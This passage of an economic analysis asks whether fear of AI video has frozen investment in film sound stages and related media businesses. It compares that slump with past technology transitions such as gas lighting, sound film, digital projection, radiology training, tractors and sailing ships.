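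Fear of AI could stop stage owners from building, but it wouldn't leave their existing stages empty. In a pure freeze, film-makers would keep renting those stages while nobody added new ones, so occupancy should hold steady or rise. The clearest sign of an AI freeze would be an owner with full stages and plenty of money declining to build. Warner Bros. Discovery had full stages, and it opened 16 new ones in March 2026. It had probably committed to them before Sora appeared, so its next decision on whether to build will be more informative.

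AI could also leave stages empty by replacing filming. Short, simple work such as commercials should go first, because early video models could only make short clips. But between 2022 and 2024, shoot days on Los Angeles stages rose from 463 to 697 for commercials and fell 41% for series, which are harder to generate because characters must look the same for hours. The worst of the slump also came too early for AI video to have led many studios to cancel series, since the best-known example from 2023 was a distorted clip of Will Smith eating spaghetti.

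Film-makers might instead be putting off productions until AI makes them cheaper. Suppose that a film costs 100 and brings in 120, and that there is an even chance that AI will cut its cost to 70 next year. Filming now gains 20, while waiting has an expected gain of (120 − 85) / 1.08 = 32.4 at an 8% discount rate. A studio should therefore delay a script that will be worth as much next year. But this reasoning applies to a single script. A studio that makes one film this year can still make another next year, when costs may be lower, and a streaming service that postponed everything would have nothing new to show its subscribers.

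Production counts show little sign of a general postponement. Film-makers started 73 films in Britain in the first half of 2026, compared with 66 a year earlier. The Los Angeles owners hosted 5% more projects in 2024 than in 2023, but the projects were shorter.

### How well the slump fits a freeze

If film is in a freeze, four things should follow. Perry's case fits them much better than the rest of the industry does.

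| Prediction | Tyler Perry | The wider industry |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived assets fall most | Fits | Mostly doesn't fit |
| Owners keep land and permits | Fits | Mixed |
| Plans react to AI releases | Fits, once | No documented case |
| Investment returns when doubts clear | Untested | Untested |

A freeze should reduce investment in stages more than in productions, because a stage lasts for decades and a film earns most of its money in a few years. But in Los Angeles, productions fell while new stages kept opening. East End Studios and Cinespace opened 11 between them in the first quarter of 2026, or 27 counting Warner's. These stages were decided on in about 2023 or earlier, so a freeze that began in 2024 might only now be affecting openings. Construction starts are the better measure, and the Stocker Street project was due to break ground two and a half years after Sora appeared. Projects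 like this one may depend on incentives, because California has a separate credit for productions that use new or renovated stages.

The evidence from land and permits is mixed. Perry has kept his land. The owners of the Fox lot are still seeking permission for nine stages, which costs little compared with building them and preserves the option to build. Other owners have left. Selling a stage or converting it into a warehouse or data center counts as exit, because the owner can't easily get a soundproofed building back if the news about AI improves. The data center plans at Wycombe and Shadowbox are therefore evidence of exit rather than waiting.

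Hackman Capital Partners is the largest case of exit. It gave up Radford and defaulted on a $100 million loan for a half-empty creative campus. Lenders are also forcing it to sell Television City, which it bought for $750 million in 2019 (Bloomberg's *LA's Television City Studio Lot Faces Sale Forced by Lenders*, 2026). The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that a plan to spend $1 billion on Radford had been due for city approval in early 2026.

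Hackman says its fund still has money for new deals, according to Bisnow's *Hackman Capital Faces $258M Default* (2026), so a lack of money may not fully explain this. When a lot is worth far less than its mortgage, an owner can do better by letting the lenders take it, even if the owner has cash. Netflix bought Radford for about a third of the amount of its mortgage. Hackman had therefore given up on the lot as well as run short of income from it.

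Netflix now holds any option to add stages at Radford. The purchase is some evidence that the company expects to film on stages for years, although the price was low enough that it might have bought the lot even if it were fairly worried about AI. Low prices for existing lots also discourage building, even without uncertainty, because few companies will pay full construction costs when they can buy a working studio out of default.

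Perry's reaction to Sora is the only documented case of an owner changing plans because of a particular AI release. Owners may have reacted privately to later models, but The Real Deal, Gerrity and FilmLA publicly attribute the slump to strikes, cheaper locations, mergers and spending cuts, and do not name AI as a cause.

Nobody can test the fourth prediction yet, because the uncertainty about AI video remains. Tax credits have brought some filming back. According to CoStar, shows with tax credits have booked new or upgraded stages at Universal, Paramount and Warner. We would expect this if costs were holding production back, but it is hard to explain if studios were mainly waiting to learn more about AI, because tax credits don't reduce that uncertainty.

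Most of the slump in film therefore looks like a fall in demand, made worse by a surplus of stages. Waiting because of AI has probably played a small part so far, though it may matter more later. With a third of Los Angeles stages empty, few owners would build new ones even without AI video. If occupancy gets back above 90% and owners still don't build, AI will be a much more likely reason.

### AI partnerships and box office

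Studios' most visible spending on new technology is in virtual production. Los Angeles stage owners recorded 81 days of it in 2022 and 264 in 2024. Orbital Studios built LED stages in 2026 at Television City, the lot that lenders are forcing Hackman to sell, and those stages are busy (Welk 2026, *Exit, Stage Left*). In Georgia, Trilith Studios has had an LED stage since 2022.

These projects are evidence against a general freeze, since owners are paying for equipment whose value depends on how AI develops. They also suggest that better AI could make stages more valuable by shifting filming there from locations. On an LED stage, software supplies the setting, but the actors still perform in a soundproofed hall. Perry worried in 2024 that he would not need locations or sets, but AI would have to replace the actors as well to leave these stages empty.

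A partnership alone doesn't show whether a studio is waiting, because a company that has given up on conventional stages would sign the same deal as one that is trying out the technology before deciding. Perry's conversion is more informative than most because he is putting the new system inside an old stage and has kept the land for the other twelve.

Box office results show that a loss of audiences does not explain the fall in studio investment, though they don't show whether that fall is a freeze. Cinemas in the UK took £996.8 million in 2025, slightly more than the £979 million that cinemas in the UK and Ireland took in 2024, according to the BFI. In *Billion-Dollar Blockbusters Won’t Revive L.A.’s Film Industry*, Sisson (2026) points out that stages in Los Angeles stayed empty in 2026 even though Christopher Nolan's film about Odysseus was a big draw.

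That isn't surprising, because feature films accounted for only 403 of the 7,940 shoot days on Los Angeles stages in 2024. Doubling film-making there would add about 5% more shoot days. The stages are used mainly for television series, which ticket sales don't pay for.

### Advertising, visual effects, stock images and games

An advertising agency rents its offices and can replace its computers in a few years. Most of the money it can't recover has gone on people, software and client relationships. The same is broadly true of a visual effects company, a stock-image library or a games studio. A freeze in these businesses would leave no empty lots, so an analyst has to look at spending that is hard to undo and can be postponed.

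New catalogues are a less likely place to find waiting than they seem. Suppose that a stock-image library spends 10 on a photo shoot that will earn 9 in the first year and 4 in the second. There is a 40% chance that AI images will wipe out the second year's income. At 8%, the shoot is worth

$$\frac{9}{1.08} + \frac{0.6 \times 4}{1.08^2} - 10 = 0.4$$

The library should go ahead with the shoot because waiting preserves no option. Customers will want new pictures next year, so commissioning this shoot doesn't use up the chance to commission another then. The library should stop only when the chance of substitution passes 51% and the shoot loses money. If libraries cut new catalogues because of AI, they are probably giving up on them. The sound stage is different because a company with one plot of land can only build on it once.

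Acquisitions are more like the stage, because a group can buy a particular visual effects company only once and can't get its money back if AI takes over the work. Buyers who were waiting to see how AI develops would likely postpone such purchases, or insist on paying part of the price later and only if profits hold up.

Large deals have continued. Omnicom agreed in December 2024 to buy Interpublic, a rival advertising group, and Getty Images and Shutterstock, two of the largest stock-image companies, agreed to merge a month later. In September 2025 investors agreed to buy the games company Electronic Arts for $55 billion. The first two deals could be a response to AI, because rivals may merge to cut costs when their market is shrinking, but even then it is hard to describe them as waiting.

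Technicolor, which owned the visual effects companies MPC and The Mill, closed much of its business in early 2025 after the Hollywood strikes cut its orders and it couldn't find new investors. Its closure isn't an example of an investment freeze caused by the option value of waiting, because the company wasn't choosing when to invest.

Staffing decisions are also evidence of whether the slump is a freeze. A firm that expects to need its artists again should keep them through a quiet period, because it would have to pay to recruit and train replacements. It would leave vacancies unfilled and use freelancers, but not make experienced people redundant. Large redundancies suggest that the firm has given up on the work or can't pay for it.

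FilmLA's figures add a little on advertising and photography, because agencies rent film stages for both.

| Year | Commercials: projects | Commercials: shoot days | Still photography: projects | Still photography: shoot days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 414 | 1,357 | 275 | 695 |
| 2021 | 338 | 1,812 | 222 | 212 |
| 2022 | 325 | 463 | 197 | 173 |
| 2023 | 276 | 393 | 134 | 118 |
| 2024 | 349 | 697 | 123 | 123 |

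Photography shoot days fell 82% in five years, but most of the fall came before 2022, when image generators first became widely available. The numbers then levelled off between 2023 and 2024, while the tools were improving quickly. The pandemic is a likelier cause of the early drop than AI. Film stages host only a small part of commercial photography, though, and agencies may have replaced cheaper shoots elsewhere with AI images.

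Games are the best candidate for a hidden freeze. A large game takes years to make, most of the cost is salaries that the publisher can't recover, and in a few years AI may make the same game much cheaper to produce. A publisher with a single valuable series has a real option to delay its next instalment. Because publishers seldom announce games they decided not to start, an outsider would have to watch for signs such as publishers with healthy sales starting fewer projects while keeping their teams on existing games and the rights to their old series.

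## Earlier transitions in which investment paused and came back

The film slump began in 2023, and nobody knows how it will end. An analyst can learn how long a pause lasts and what follows it from industries that faced a new technology in the past, but needs the same facts about each one: when firms learned of the threat, how far investment fell, how long it stayed down, what brought it back, and whether firms were waiting for more information or had some other reason not to invest.

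If investment began to fall before anyone had heard of the threat, something else must have started the fall. The way a pause ended is often the best clue to its cause, because spending that firms have only postponed tends to jump as soon as the uncertainty is resolved.

Past pauses in investment are hard to identify from old records, because newspapers printed share prices every day while few companies published what they spent on new plant. Many famous stories of threatened industries are therefore about share prices rather than investment. A share price reflects what investors think existing assets will earn, so it can fall by a fifth while the company goes on building.

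### Gas lighting after 1878

In the 1870s gas lit British streets, shops and better-off homes. Electric lamps existed, but they were arc lamps, far too bright for a room. In July 1877 a Russian engineer's improved arc lamp set off a first panic, in which The Spectator reported that gas shares lost about a twelfth of their value on average. On 8 October 1878 The Times printed Thomas Edison's announcement that he could divide the electric light into as many small lamps as he liked. A New York newspaper added that it would cost about 5% as much as gas. The Spectator reported that many gas shares fell 5–10% that week. *Fall in Gas Shares* (Lyttelton Times, 1879) gives prices for 25 October that were 9–23% below those of late August.

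The panic had begun before the announcement appeared. *Telegram from George Edward Gouraud to Thomas Alva Edison, October 7th, 1878*, sent by Edison's associate in London, describes it as already under way. Gouraud added that a large group of investors was forming to exploit electric light but was hesitating over which system to choose, and he offered to publish a letter that would delay anyone's purchase until they could see Edison's system. Buyers of the new technology were plainly waiting in October 1878, and Edison's side hoped to prolong the wait. An early announcement is supposed to have hurt Osborne's sales of its existing computers, but Edison had no older product to lose sales of, so his announcement could hurt his rivals instead.

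Gas shares recovered within months. *Gas Versus Electricity*, a Nature article that seems to date from early 1879, says they had been rising steadily for weeks and attributes the scare partly to visitors who had returned from Paris impressed by its electric lights. When Edison announced a practical indoor lamp at the end of 1879, shares lost another 5–10%. This time, according to The Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement* (1880), most shareholders were waiting to see the lamp for themselves before selling.

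The prices also show how serious investors thought the threat was. One class of shares in the Gas Light and Coke Company, London's largest supplier, could pay no more than 7 a year on a face value of 100. Its price fell from about 132 to 110, which raised the yield from 5.3% to 6.4%, assuming it paid the full 7. In the sudden-loss model, that rise of 1.1 points means a hazard rate of 1.1% a year, or a median wait of more than 60 years before gas became worthless. Even during the panic, investors were pricing in a slow decline. They were roughly right about lighting, a market that gas had largely lost in Britain by the middle of the next century.

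The fall in share prices could have reduced investment without any firm choosing to wait. Matthews (1981), in *The London Gasworks*, explains that Gas Light and Coke had agreed in 1876 to sell new shares by auction instead of to existing shareholders at face value. A lower share price meant that it raised less money per share, so a new gasworks cost more to finance.

London's gas companies seem to have spent little in the years after the scare. Matthews estimates that they spent an average of £127,000 a year on extending their works in 1880–84, compared with £320,000 in 1890–92, and writes that in 1891 Gas Light and Coke was mostly paying for extensions it had withheld in the previous decade. Demand doesn't explain the difference. The companies made 3,738 million cubic feet more gas in 1884 than in 1879, and 2,206 million more in 1892 than in 1889, so they spent about £170 for each extra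 million cubic feet in the first period and £435 in the second. We would expect figures like these if the companies had been running down their spare capacity and then had to catch up.

Investment in gas looks as if it was postponed, but the reason is uncertain. Matthews doesn't blame electricity and argues that historians have exaggerated its challenge, since gas remained the cheaper light until the First World War. Spending in the 1890s also included unusually large items, such as a gasholder for the South Metropolitan company. Gas may be a case of waiting, but this evidence doesn't prove it, and the well-known fall in gas shares isn't evidence either way.

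Electricity did not reduce the demand for gas in the following decades. London's gas output rose 62% between 1878 and 1890. In *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (1993), Shiman reports that electric street lighting was said to increase gas sales, because people used to bright streets burned more gas indoors. At its 1892 meeting, the Gas Light and Coke Company said that under 1.25% of its customers used electric light, and it declared a 12% dividend, according to The Open University's *It's 1892 and the future's bright*.

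The companies also found new customers. Their first joint sales effort was an exhibition at London's Crystal Palace in 1882–83, where gas appliances filled half the hall and electrical ones the other half (Hide 2010, *Profession versus Trade*). They rented out cookers and installed meters that took a penny at a time, which brought in working-class homes. In the 1890s they adopted the Welsbach mantle, a mesh that glows in the flame and made gas lighting about five times as efficient, according to *British Gas plc*. Only some of this was a response to Edison. London's companies were already promoting gas cooking in the 1870s, and Matthews attributes most of the growth of gas cooking to a 40% fall in the price of gas between the 1860s and 1890. Shareholders' paid-in capital in Britain's statutory gas companies was still growing a generation later, from £75.4 million in 1911 to £81.5 million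 in 1919, according to parliamentary debates recorded in Hansard (1930).

The best-documented investment slump was in electricity. British investors rushed into electrical companies in 1882, but the boom collapsed the same year. By 1890 Britain had 700 arc lamps on its streets, while the United States had 235,000 in use. Many historians have blamed cheap gas or a restrictive law of 1882. Kennedy and Delargy (2020), in *Shorting the Future*, found that neither had a perceptible effect on the industry's launch, and they blame self-serving managers at its most prominent firm for squandering the money the firm had raised. The slump occurred in the new industry, so an analyst who looked only at the threatened one would have missed it.

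### Sound film, 1927–28

Warner Bros. showed its first feature with a recorded score in August 1926, using Vitaphone, which played a disc in time with the film. Rival systems printed the sound on the film. A studio that chose badly would have films that many cinemas couldn't play, and cinemas owned by one studio relied on films from the others. In February 1927 the five largest producers signed an agreement to act together and adopt whichever system proved best. *Introduction of studio system and institutionalized mode of production* (2018) lists them as MGM, Universal, First National, Paramount and Producers Distributing Corporation.

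The five also had a commercial objection to Vitaphone, since a licence would have made them customers of a competitor, Warner Bros. According to *Battle of the Giants*, Western Electric, which had developed the equipment, renegotiated its contract with Warner in May 1927 so that the five could deal directly with Western Electric. The technical comparison continued for another year. Paramount, MGM and United Artists signed on 14 May 1928 according to *Sound motion pictures* (1929), or on 11 May according to Gomery's *Sound Technology Revolutionizes the Motion-Picture Industry* (2023).

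The pause therefore lasted about 15 months. Terra Media instead dates the agreement to May 1927, with a planned term of one year and United Artists as a party, which would make the pause 12 months. On either account it was short, and it covered only sound equipment. The five kept making silent films throughout, so there is no reason to think their total investment fell.

The studios' delay is the clearest example of waiting among the cases here, because they had the money, put their intention to wait in writing and spent heavily once they had chosen. A small calculation shows why they held off. Suppose that a system costs 10 to install and brings in an extra 3 in its first year, and that there is an even chance the industry will settle on the other system and the studio will have to buy again. At a discount rate of 8%, waiting a year gives up income with a present value of 2.8. It saves 4.6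 in expected replacement costs and 0.7 in interest, or 5.4 in total after rounding, so the studio should wait.

If all the big producers commit to the same system, the risk of replacement disappears, waiting saves only the 0.7, and each studio should buy at once. The five supplied so many of the films shown in cinemas that their choice would practically decide the standard. The sound films that Warner Bros. and Fox were releasing gave them information about which system worked better, but their main uncertainty was about what the others would choose. Their agreement first prolonged the wait and then ended it. Studio owners worried about AI can't copy this, because no agreement among them will determine how good video models become.

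Once the studios had signed, they moved quickly. *The New Entertainment Vitamin, 1928–1929* recounts that they had already begun selling the next season's films to cinemas, and that they announced 200 of them would have sound because they feared a competitor would get ahead and leave them with silent films nobody wanted. A trade journalist quoted in *Boom to Bust* complained of a "stampede toward sound" that had abandoned all signs of reason. Fear of choosing the wrong equipment had justified waiting in 1927, but it now justified speed because the risk lay in keeping the old equipment.

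The pause ended in weeks for the producers, but cinemas took years to convert to sound. According to *The Birth of the Talkies*, 157 of some 20,000 American cinemas could show sound films at the start of 1928, and 1,046 could within a year, which still left roughly 95% of them silent. Studios needed to equip only a few stages each, while thousands of separate cinema owners had to find the money and then wait for someone to install the equipment.

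### Digital projection, 1999–2013

Seventy years later, cinemas had to replace their projectors again. George Lucas's first *Star Wars* prequel played digitally on four American screens in June 1999, and from then on cinema owners knew that digital files would probably replace reels of film. They had little reason to hurry, because film projectors last for decades and audiences hardly noticed the difference between film and digital. They also had good reason to wait, because nobody had agreed on standards for resolution, file format or security.

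Seven Hollywood studios formed a joint venture in 2002 to write a common specification for digital cinema and published it in July 2005. Up to that point the transition resembled the one to sound film, but was slower. Cinemas seem to have been waiting for more than the standard, because at the end of 2008, more than three years later, only about 5,500 of some 39,000 American screens were digital.

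The obstacle was that cinemas would have to pay for projectors that saved the studios money. To illustrate with round numbers, a digital projector costs $70,000 and lasts ten years. Its screen shows 15 new films a year, and the studios save $1,000 on each by not making and shipping a print.

| Who pays | Cinema's NPV | Studios' NPV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema pays for everything | −$70,000 | +$100,700 | +$30,700 |
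| Studios pay the cinema $800 per film | +$10,500 | +$20,100 | +$30,700 |

At a discount rate of 8% the projector is worth buying, but a cinema acting alone would lose the full cost. It would refuse to buy even if it were certain about the technology, so the value of waiting does not explain the refusal. The solution was a "virtual print fee", which the studio paid the cinema for each film shown digitally until the projector had paid for itself.

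The financial crisis interrupted financing for American cinemas' conversion to digital projection. In October 2008, just after credit markets shut, a company owned by the three largest American chains, AMC, Cinemark and Regal, announced fee agreements with several studios, but it did not raise $660 million until March 2010. Conversion then sped up, and by the end of 2013 more than 90% of American screens were digital. Paramount stopped sending film prints to American cinemas at about that time, which left the remaining owners no choice but to convert.

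In the 11 years between the first screenings and the loans, the industry waited for a standard, argued over who should pay and ran short of credit. An economist looking only at sales of digital projectors might attribute the whole delay to uncertainty. Film-makers who adopt AI production systems could face the same dispute over who should pay, for example if a visual effects company has to pay for a system whose savings go to the studio that hires it.

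### Radiology after 2016

Firms can also respond to a forecast by abandoning the old skill or asset before the new technology is ready. Hospitals had a reason to do so in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

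Hospitals didn't follow the advice. American programmes offered a record of about 1,200 radiology training posts in 2025, and employers were struggling to fill vacancies for qualified radiologists. Applications had slumped earlier, but they reached their low point around 2015, when new radiologists were finding it hard to get jobs. In surveys during the following years, some medical students said that fear of AI had put them off the specialty, but programmes still filled nearly all their posts.

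Hospitals bought AI, and hundreds of programs for reading scans had regulatory approval by the mid-2020s. But each program typically looked for a few conditions in one kind of scan, and radiologists also decide which scans to order, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result. Demand for scans also kept growing. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. His forecast may still prove correct, so the timing matters to anyone deciding how many doctors to train.

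Suppose a country had taken his advice for five years, starting in 2017. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so the shortage would have begun in 2022, just when the programmes reopened. If 3% of radiologists retire each year and nobody qualifies for five years, the workforce shrinks by 14% by 2027. To restore the workforce to its old size over the next ten years, the country would have to train 40% more people a year than before. This assumes that demand for scans stays flat.

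Had AI replaced radiologists on schedule, continuing to train them would also have been a mistake. The country would have wasted five years' worth of training. Let $C$ be the cost of carrying on if the substitution arrives on time, $S$ the cost of having stopped if it arrives late, and $p$ the probability that it is on time. Stopping is the better choice only if

$$p\,C > (1-p)\,S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{S}{S+C}$$

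If a shortage costs three times as much as the wasted training, the country should stop training only when it is at least 75% sure of the date. The usual advice to wait assumes that a firm can invest later at little extra cost. It can't when training takes five years, and a decision to wait is then hard to undo. Halving the intake would have reduced both possible losses but made some loss certain.

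### Combustion engines in the 2020s

Several car makers stopped investing in combustion engines, or said they would. In January 2021 General Motors set a goal of ending exhaust emissions from its new cars and light trucks by 2035. A few months later Audi announced that every new model it launched from 2026 would be electric. In July 2021 Mercedes-Benz said it would cut investment in combustion engines and plug-in hybrids by 80% between 2019 and 2026, to be ready to sell only electric cars by 2030 wherever the market allowed.

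Electric car sales grew, but more slowly than these plans required. Mercedes gave up its 2030 goal in February 2024 and said it would keep updating its combustion models into the next decade. Audi dropped its end date in 2025. General Motors had already announced more than $850 million for a new generation of V8 engines in January 2023, and in May 2025 it committed another $888 million to an engine plant near Buffalo, New York, where it had planned to make electric motors.

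The pause lasted two to four years, depending on the company. Mercedes abandoned its planned 80% cut before the period ended, so that figure overstates how far its spending fell. The figure also doesn't represent the industry, because Toyota and others never made such a promise and kept investing in hybrids.

These companies cut spending on engines to pay for electric cars because they believed they knew the outcome, not because they were waiting for uncertainty to clear. In the terms used for the sound stage, they had given up on a project that turned out to be alive. Part of the threat came from government policy, which can change. The European Union had decided to end sales of new cars that emit carbon dioxide by 2035, but the European Commission proposed a softer target in December 2025. American buyers lost their federal tax credit for electric cars in September of that year. A forecast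 that depends on a law should therefore include the probability that the law will stay in force.

Leaving an old technology early can be expensive, as Porsche found. It planned to replace the petrol version of the Macan, its best-selling small SUV, with an electric one. Porsche chose not to update the petrol car for new European cybersecurity rules, and had to stop selling it in the European Union in 2024. When electric sales disappointed, the company started work on another SUV with a combustion engine, which it expected to launch around 2028. That would leave its EU dealers without a petrol car of that size for about four years. In September 2025 Porsche warned that changes to its model plans would reduce that year's operating profit by up to €1.8 billion, though much of this came from writing down an electric platform that it had postponed.

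The rule for radiologists works here too. Suppose that keeping an old model legal and competitive costs 10 a year for three years, so $C$ is 30, and that a company without one loses 40 a year for four years if electric cars arrive late, so $S$ is 160. The company should then drop the model only if it is more than 84% sure that the switch will happen on time. The updates are the price of an option, and in this example the price is low. A company that dismisses its engine designers and lets its suppliers close loses that option, and would have to pay far more to get it back.

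### How large and how long

| Case | Threat became known | What fell, and by how much | Length | What ended it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas lighting, London | 1877–78 | Shares, by 9–23%; spending on works in 1880–84 was 60% below that of 1890–92 | Months for shares, up to a decade for works | Need for more capacity | Waiting possible, not shown |
| Sound film, five US studios | 1926 | Purchases of sound systems, nearly to zero; silent film-making continued | 12–15 months | Joint choice of a system | Waiting |
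| Digital projection, US | 1999 | Only the rate of adoption is known: about 14% of screens after nine years | 11 years | A standard, fees from studios, then loans | Waiting, then who pays, then lack of credit |
| Radiology training, US | 2016 | Nothing; training posts reached a record in 2025 | None | | Hospitals ignored the forecast |
| Combustion engines | About 2021 | Planned spending at Mercedes, by 80% | 2–4 years | Slow electric sales, looser rules | Early exit, then reversal |

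The pauses in the table have no typical length that could be applied to film. The shortest ended because five companies could settle the question among themselves, and the longest was three delays in a row. Only one row records a measured fall in an industry's investment, and the reason for that fall is the least certain in the table.

The cases are also a biased sample. People remember gas in 1878 because of Edison and the panic, and radiology because a famous scientist made a confident prediction with a date. Suppose 100 industries face a serious threat from a new technology. Investment stops and then returns dramatically in 10 of them, and barely changes or fades over decades in the other 90. If writers cover 8 of the 10 but only 9 of the 90, nearly half of the recorded cases will be dramatic pauses, when the true share is one in ten.

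Choosing cases because investment came back makes this worse, since that is the outcome an analyst wants to predict. For a fairer sample, an analyst could take every industry that one newspaper described as threatened in a given year and follow all of them for twenty years, including those now forgotten. In October 1878, for example, The Spectator expressed pity for tin miners, coal owners and makers of cotton shirting alongside the gas shareholders.

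## Earlier transitions in which investment did not come back

Investment in farm horses, sailing ships and steam-powered factories dwindled and never revived, whereas gas companies, film studios and car makers resumed investing after a scare. The cases without a recovery have their own selection bias, because historians chose them knowing that the old technology lost. They still show how quickly investment falls when owners are right to stop, and how long the old assets stay in use afterwards.

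### Farm horses and tractors

In 1910 American farms ran on horses and mules, and the few tractors were huge machines that could do little except plough. Henry Ford's small, mass-produced Fordson arrived in 1917, and in 1924 the Farmall became the first tractor that could work between rows of growing crops. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) compiles figures for both draft animals and tractors.

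| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms with a tractor | 3.6% | 13.5% | 23.1% | 46.9% | 72.3% (1959) |
| Horsepower from animals, millions | 21.0 | 16.5 | 13.6 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Horsepower from tractors, millions | 2.5 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 54.9 | 86.3 |

Breeders cut back long before farmers stopped using horses. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed studs peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of what it had been a decade earlier. The number of working animals did not peak until 1923, at 20.7 million, because horses born during the First World War were still growing up. By the mid-1920s, animals made up 15–30% of the power farmers were adding, although they still supplied more than half of the power in use.

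In 1931 the US Department of Agriculture reported that breeders were producing only half of the 1 million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts needed each year to maintain the herd. Farms then had about 19 million horses and mules, so the shortfall would shrink the herd by 3–4% a year. The animals' average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

Olmstead and Rhode explain the fall in breeding by the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of rearing one. Economists call the same ratio for a company's assets Tobin's q. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by 7–9%, spread over about three years, roughly the time it takes to rear a horse.

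Breeders who respond to prices in this way are choosing not to breed individual horses that would not earn back their upkeep. A low price alone doesn't prove that they were giving up rather than waiting, because waiting in a competitive industry can also push an asset's value below its cost. But waiting should end when some uncertainty is resolved, and that did not happen here. Breeding followed the price ratio down through the early 1920s, recovered slightly in the mid-1930s, when the Depression had slowed the spread of tractors, and then fell again. An analyst who saw only the recovery might have mistaken the earlier fall for a freeze.

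The tractor was one of several causes. Cars and trucks were also replacing horses in towns, where the number of horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to about 380,000 in 1925, and farm prices collapsed in the early 1920s.

Horse prices also fell in places that had hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had already halved since 1920. Northern farmers were selling their surplus horses, and Caterpillar's dealers in California shipped the horses they took as trade-ins to the South. Film stages can't be shipped, but lower rents can attract productions from other regions. If AI emptied stages in Los Angeles, landlords there could cut their rents and draw work away from Georgia, and stage construction in Georgia would stop before any local producer had used AI.

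### Why farmers bought tractors slowly

Farmers took decades to switch from horses to tractors, and economists have often thought them too slow. Sally Clarke estimated that in the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Manuelli and Seshadri argue that well-informed farmers would have switched at the same pace.

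In their model, farmers rent everything they use and pick the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year. Leaving out running costs, the yearly rent on a new tractor is

$$\text{rent} = p\left[1 - \frac{1-\delta}{1+r}\cdot\frac{\gamma_t}{\gamma_{t+1}}\right]$$

where $p$ is its price, $\delta$ the rate at which it wears out, $r$ the interest rate and $\gamma$ the amount of tractor quality a dollar buys. Take a tractor that costs $1,000 and wears out at 10% a year, with interest at 8%. If tractors aren't improving, the rent is $167. If the same quality will cost 5% less next year, the rent is $208, because the owner has to make up for the fall in the tractor's resale value. Manuelli and Seshadri call this the equivalent, in a world with perfect rental markets, of the option value of waiting. But it doesn't depend on uncertainty. The farmers in the model know that tractors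 will improve, so they have nothing to learn by holding off.

Tractor quality and farm wages drive adoption in the model. Quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Wages, after inflation, barely moved until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses take more labour than tractors, so they became expensive to use only when wages rose. The model implies that there would have been about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages had stayed at their 1910 level, and far fewer still if quality had not improved. An economist who treats a 1910 tractor as equal to a 1960 one will therefore wrongly conclude that farmers were slow to adopt tractors.

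The model was built to match farm data for 1910 and 1960, so the test is how well it fits the years in between. It tracks the number of tractors closely and farm employment fairly well, but after 1940 it predicts a faster decline in horses than occurred.

Olmstead and Rhode argue that cheap horses delayed the adoption of tractors, especially in the South. But Manuelli and Seshadri find that holding horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changes tractor adoption in their model, because the horse itself is a small part of the cost of working with horses. On either account, breeders were right to breed fewer horses.

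The tractor industry also slumped. The number of American manufacturers rose from 6 in 1905 to 186 in 1921. In January 1922 Ford cut the price of the Fordson from $625 to $395, and by 1924 about two-thirds of the manufacturers had left the business. As with British electricity in the 1880s, many investors who backed the winning technology lost their money.

### Sailing ships on long routes

Shipowners kept ordering sailing ships for decades after steamships began carrying cargo. The economic historian Knick Harley explains why in a chapter of Fischer and Panting (1985), *Change and Adaptation in Maritime History*. A steamer had to carry its own coal, which on a long voyage took up space that could have held cargo. In the mid-1850s, moving a million ton-miles of cargo by steamer cost about £138 on a 500-mile voyage and £183 on a 10,000-mile one. Engines then burned about five pounds of coal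 per horsepower per hour. By 1890 they burned 1.5, and steam had taken over one route after another, starting with the shortest.

| About | Voyage on which steam had begun to match sail for bulk cargo | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 |
| 1865 | Mediterranean fruit and cotton | Up to 3,000 |
| 1870 | Bombay, through the Suez Canal | 6,200 |
| 1880 | Calcutta, through the canal | 8,200 |
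| 1895 | West coast of America | 13,500 |

A shipowner who expected steam to take over could therefore still be right to order a sailing ship. Suppose a ship costs 100, lasts 20 years and has no scrap value. At a discount rate of 8%, it has to earn 10.2 a year to break even. If steam will make it worthless after 15 years, it has to earn only 11.7. If steam will make it worthless after 5 years, it has to earn 25. Steam was still a distant threat on the San Francisco grain route in 1880, and Harley finds that earnings there justified new sailing ships until at least the 1890s.

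Unlike a sound stage, a ship that lost its route could also move to a longer one or be sold to another owner. At the conference where Harley presented the chapter, the shipping historian Robin Craig said that the growth of German and Scandinavian fleets had raised the price British owners could get for second-hand vessels.

The opening of the Suez Canal in November 1869 came closest to causing a sudden loss for owners of sailing ships. It cut the voyage from Britain to Bombay from 11,500 miles to 6,200, but sailing ships couldn't use it in practice. Shipyards had a five-year boom in steamers. Yet sailing ships still made up about a third of the tonnage arriving in Britain from Bombay and neighbouring Sind throughout the 1870s, because their owners had already paid for them. The vessel accounted for about a third of the long-run cost of shipping, so freight rates could fall by that third before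 owners did better to lay their ships up.

For a time, steamships created work for sailing ships. Steamers needed coal at ports around the world, and on long routes sailing ships delivered it more cheaply. One estimate in *The Collier Problem* is that the British line P&O needed 170 sailing ships to supply 50 steamers. The LED stages that film companies have been opening may be a similar case, with generative AI needing them until it improves enough to do without them.

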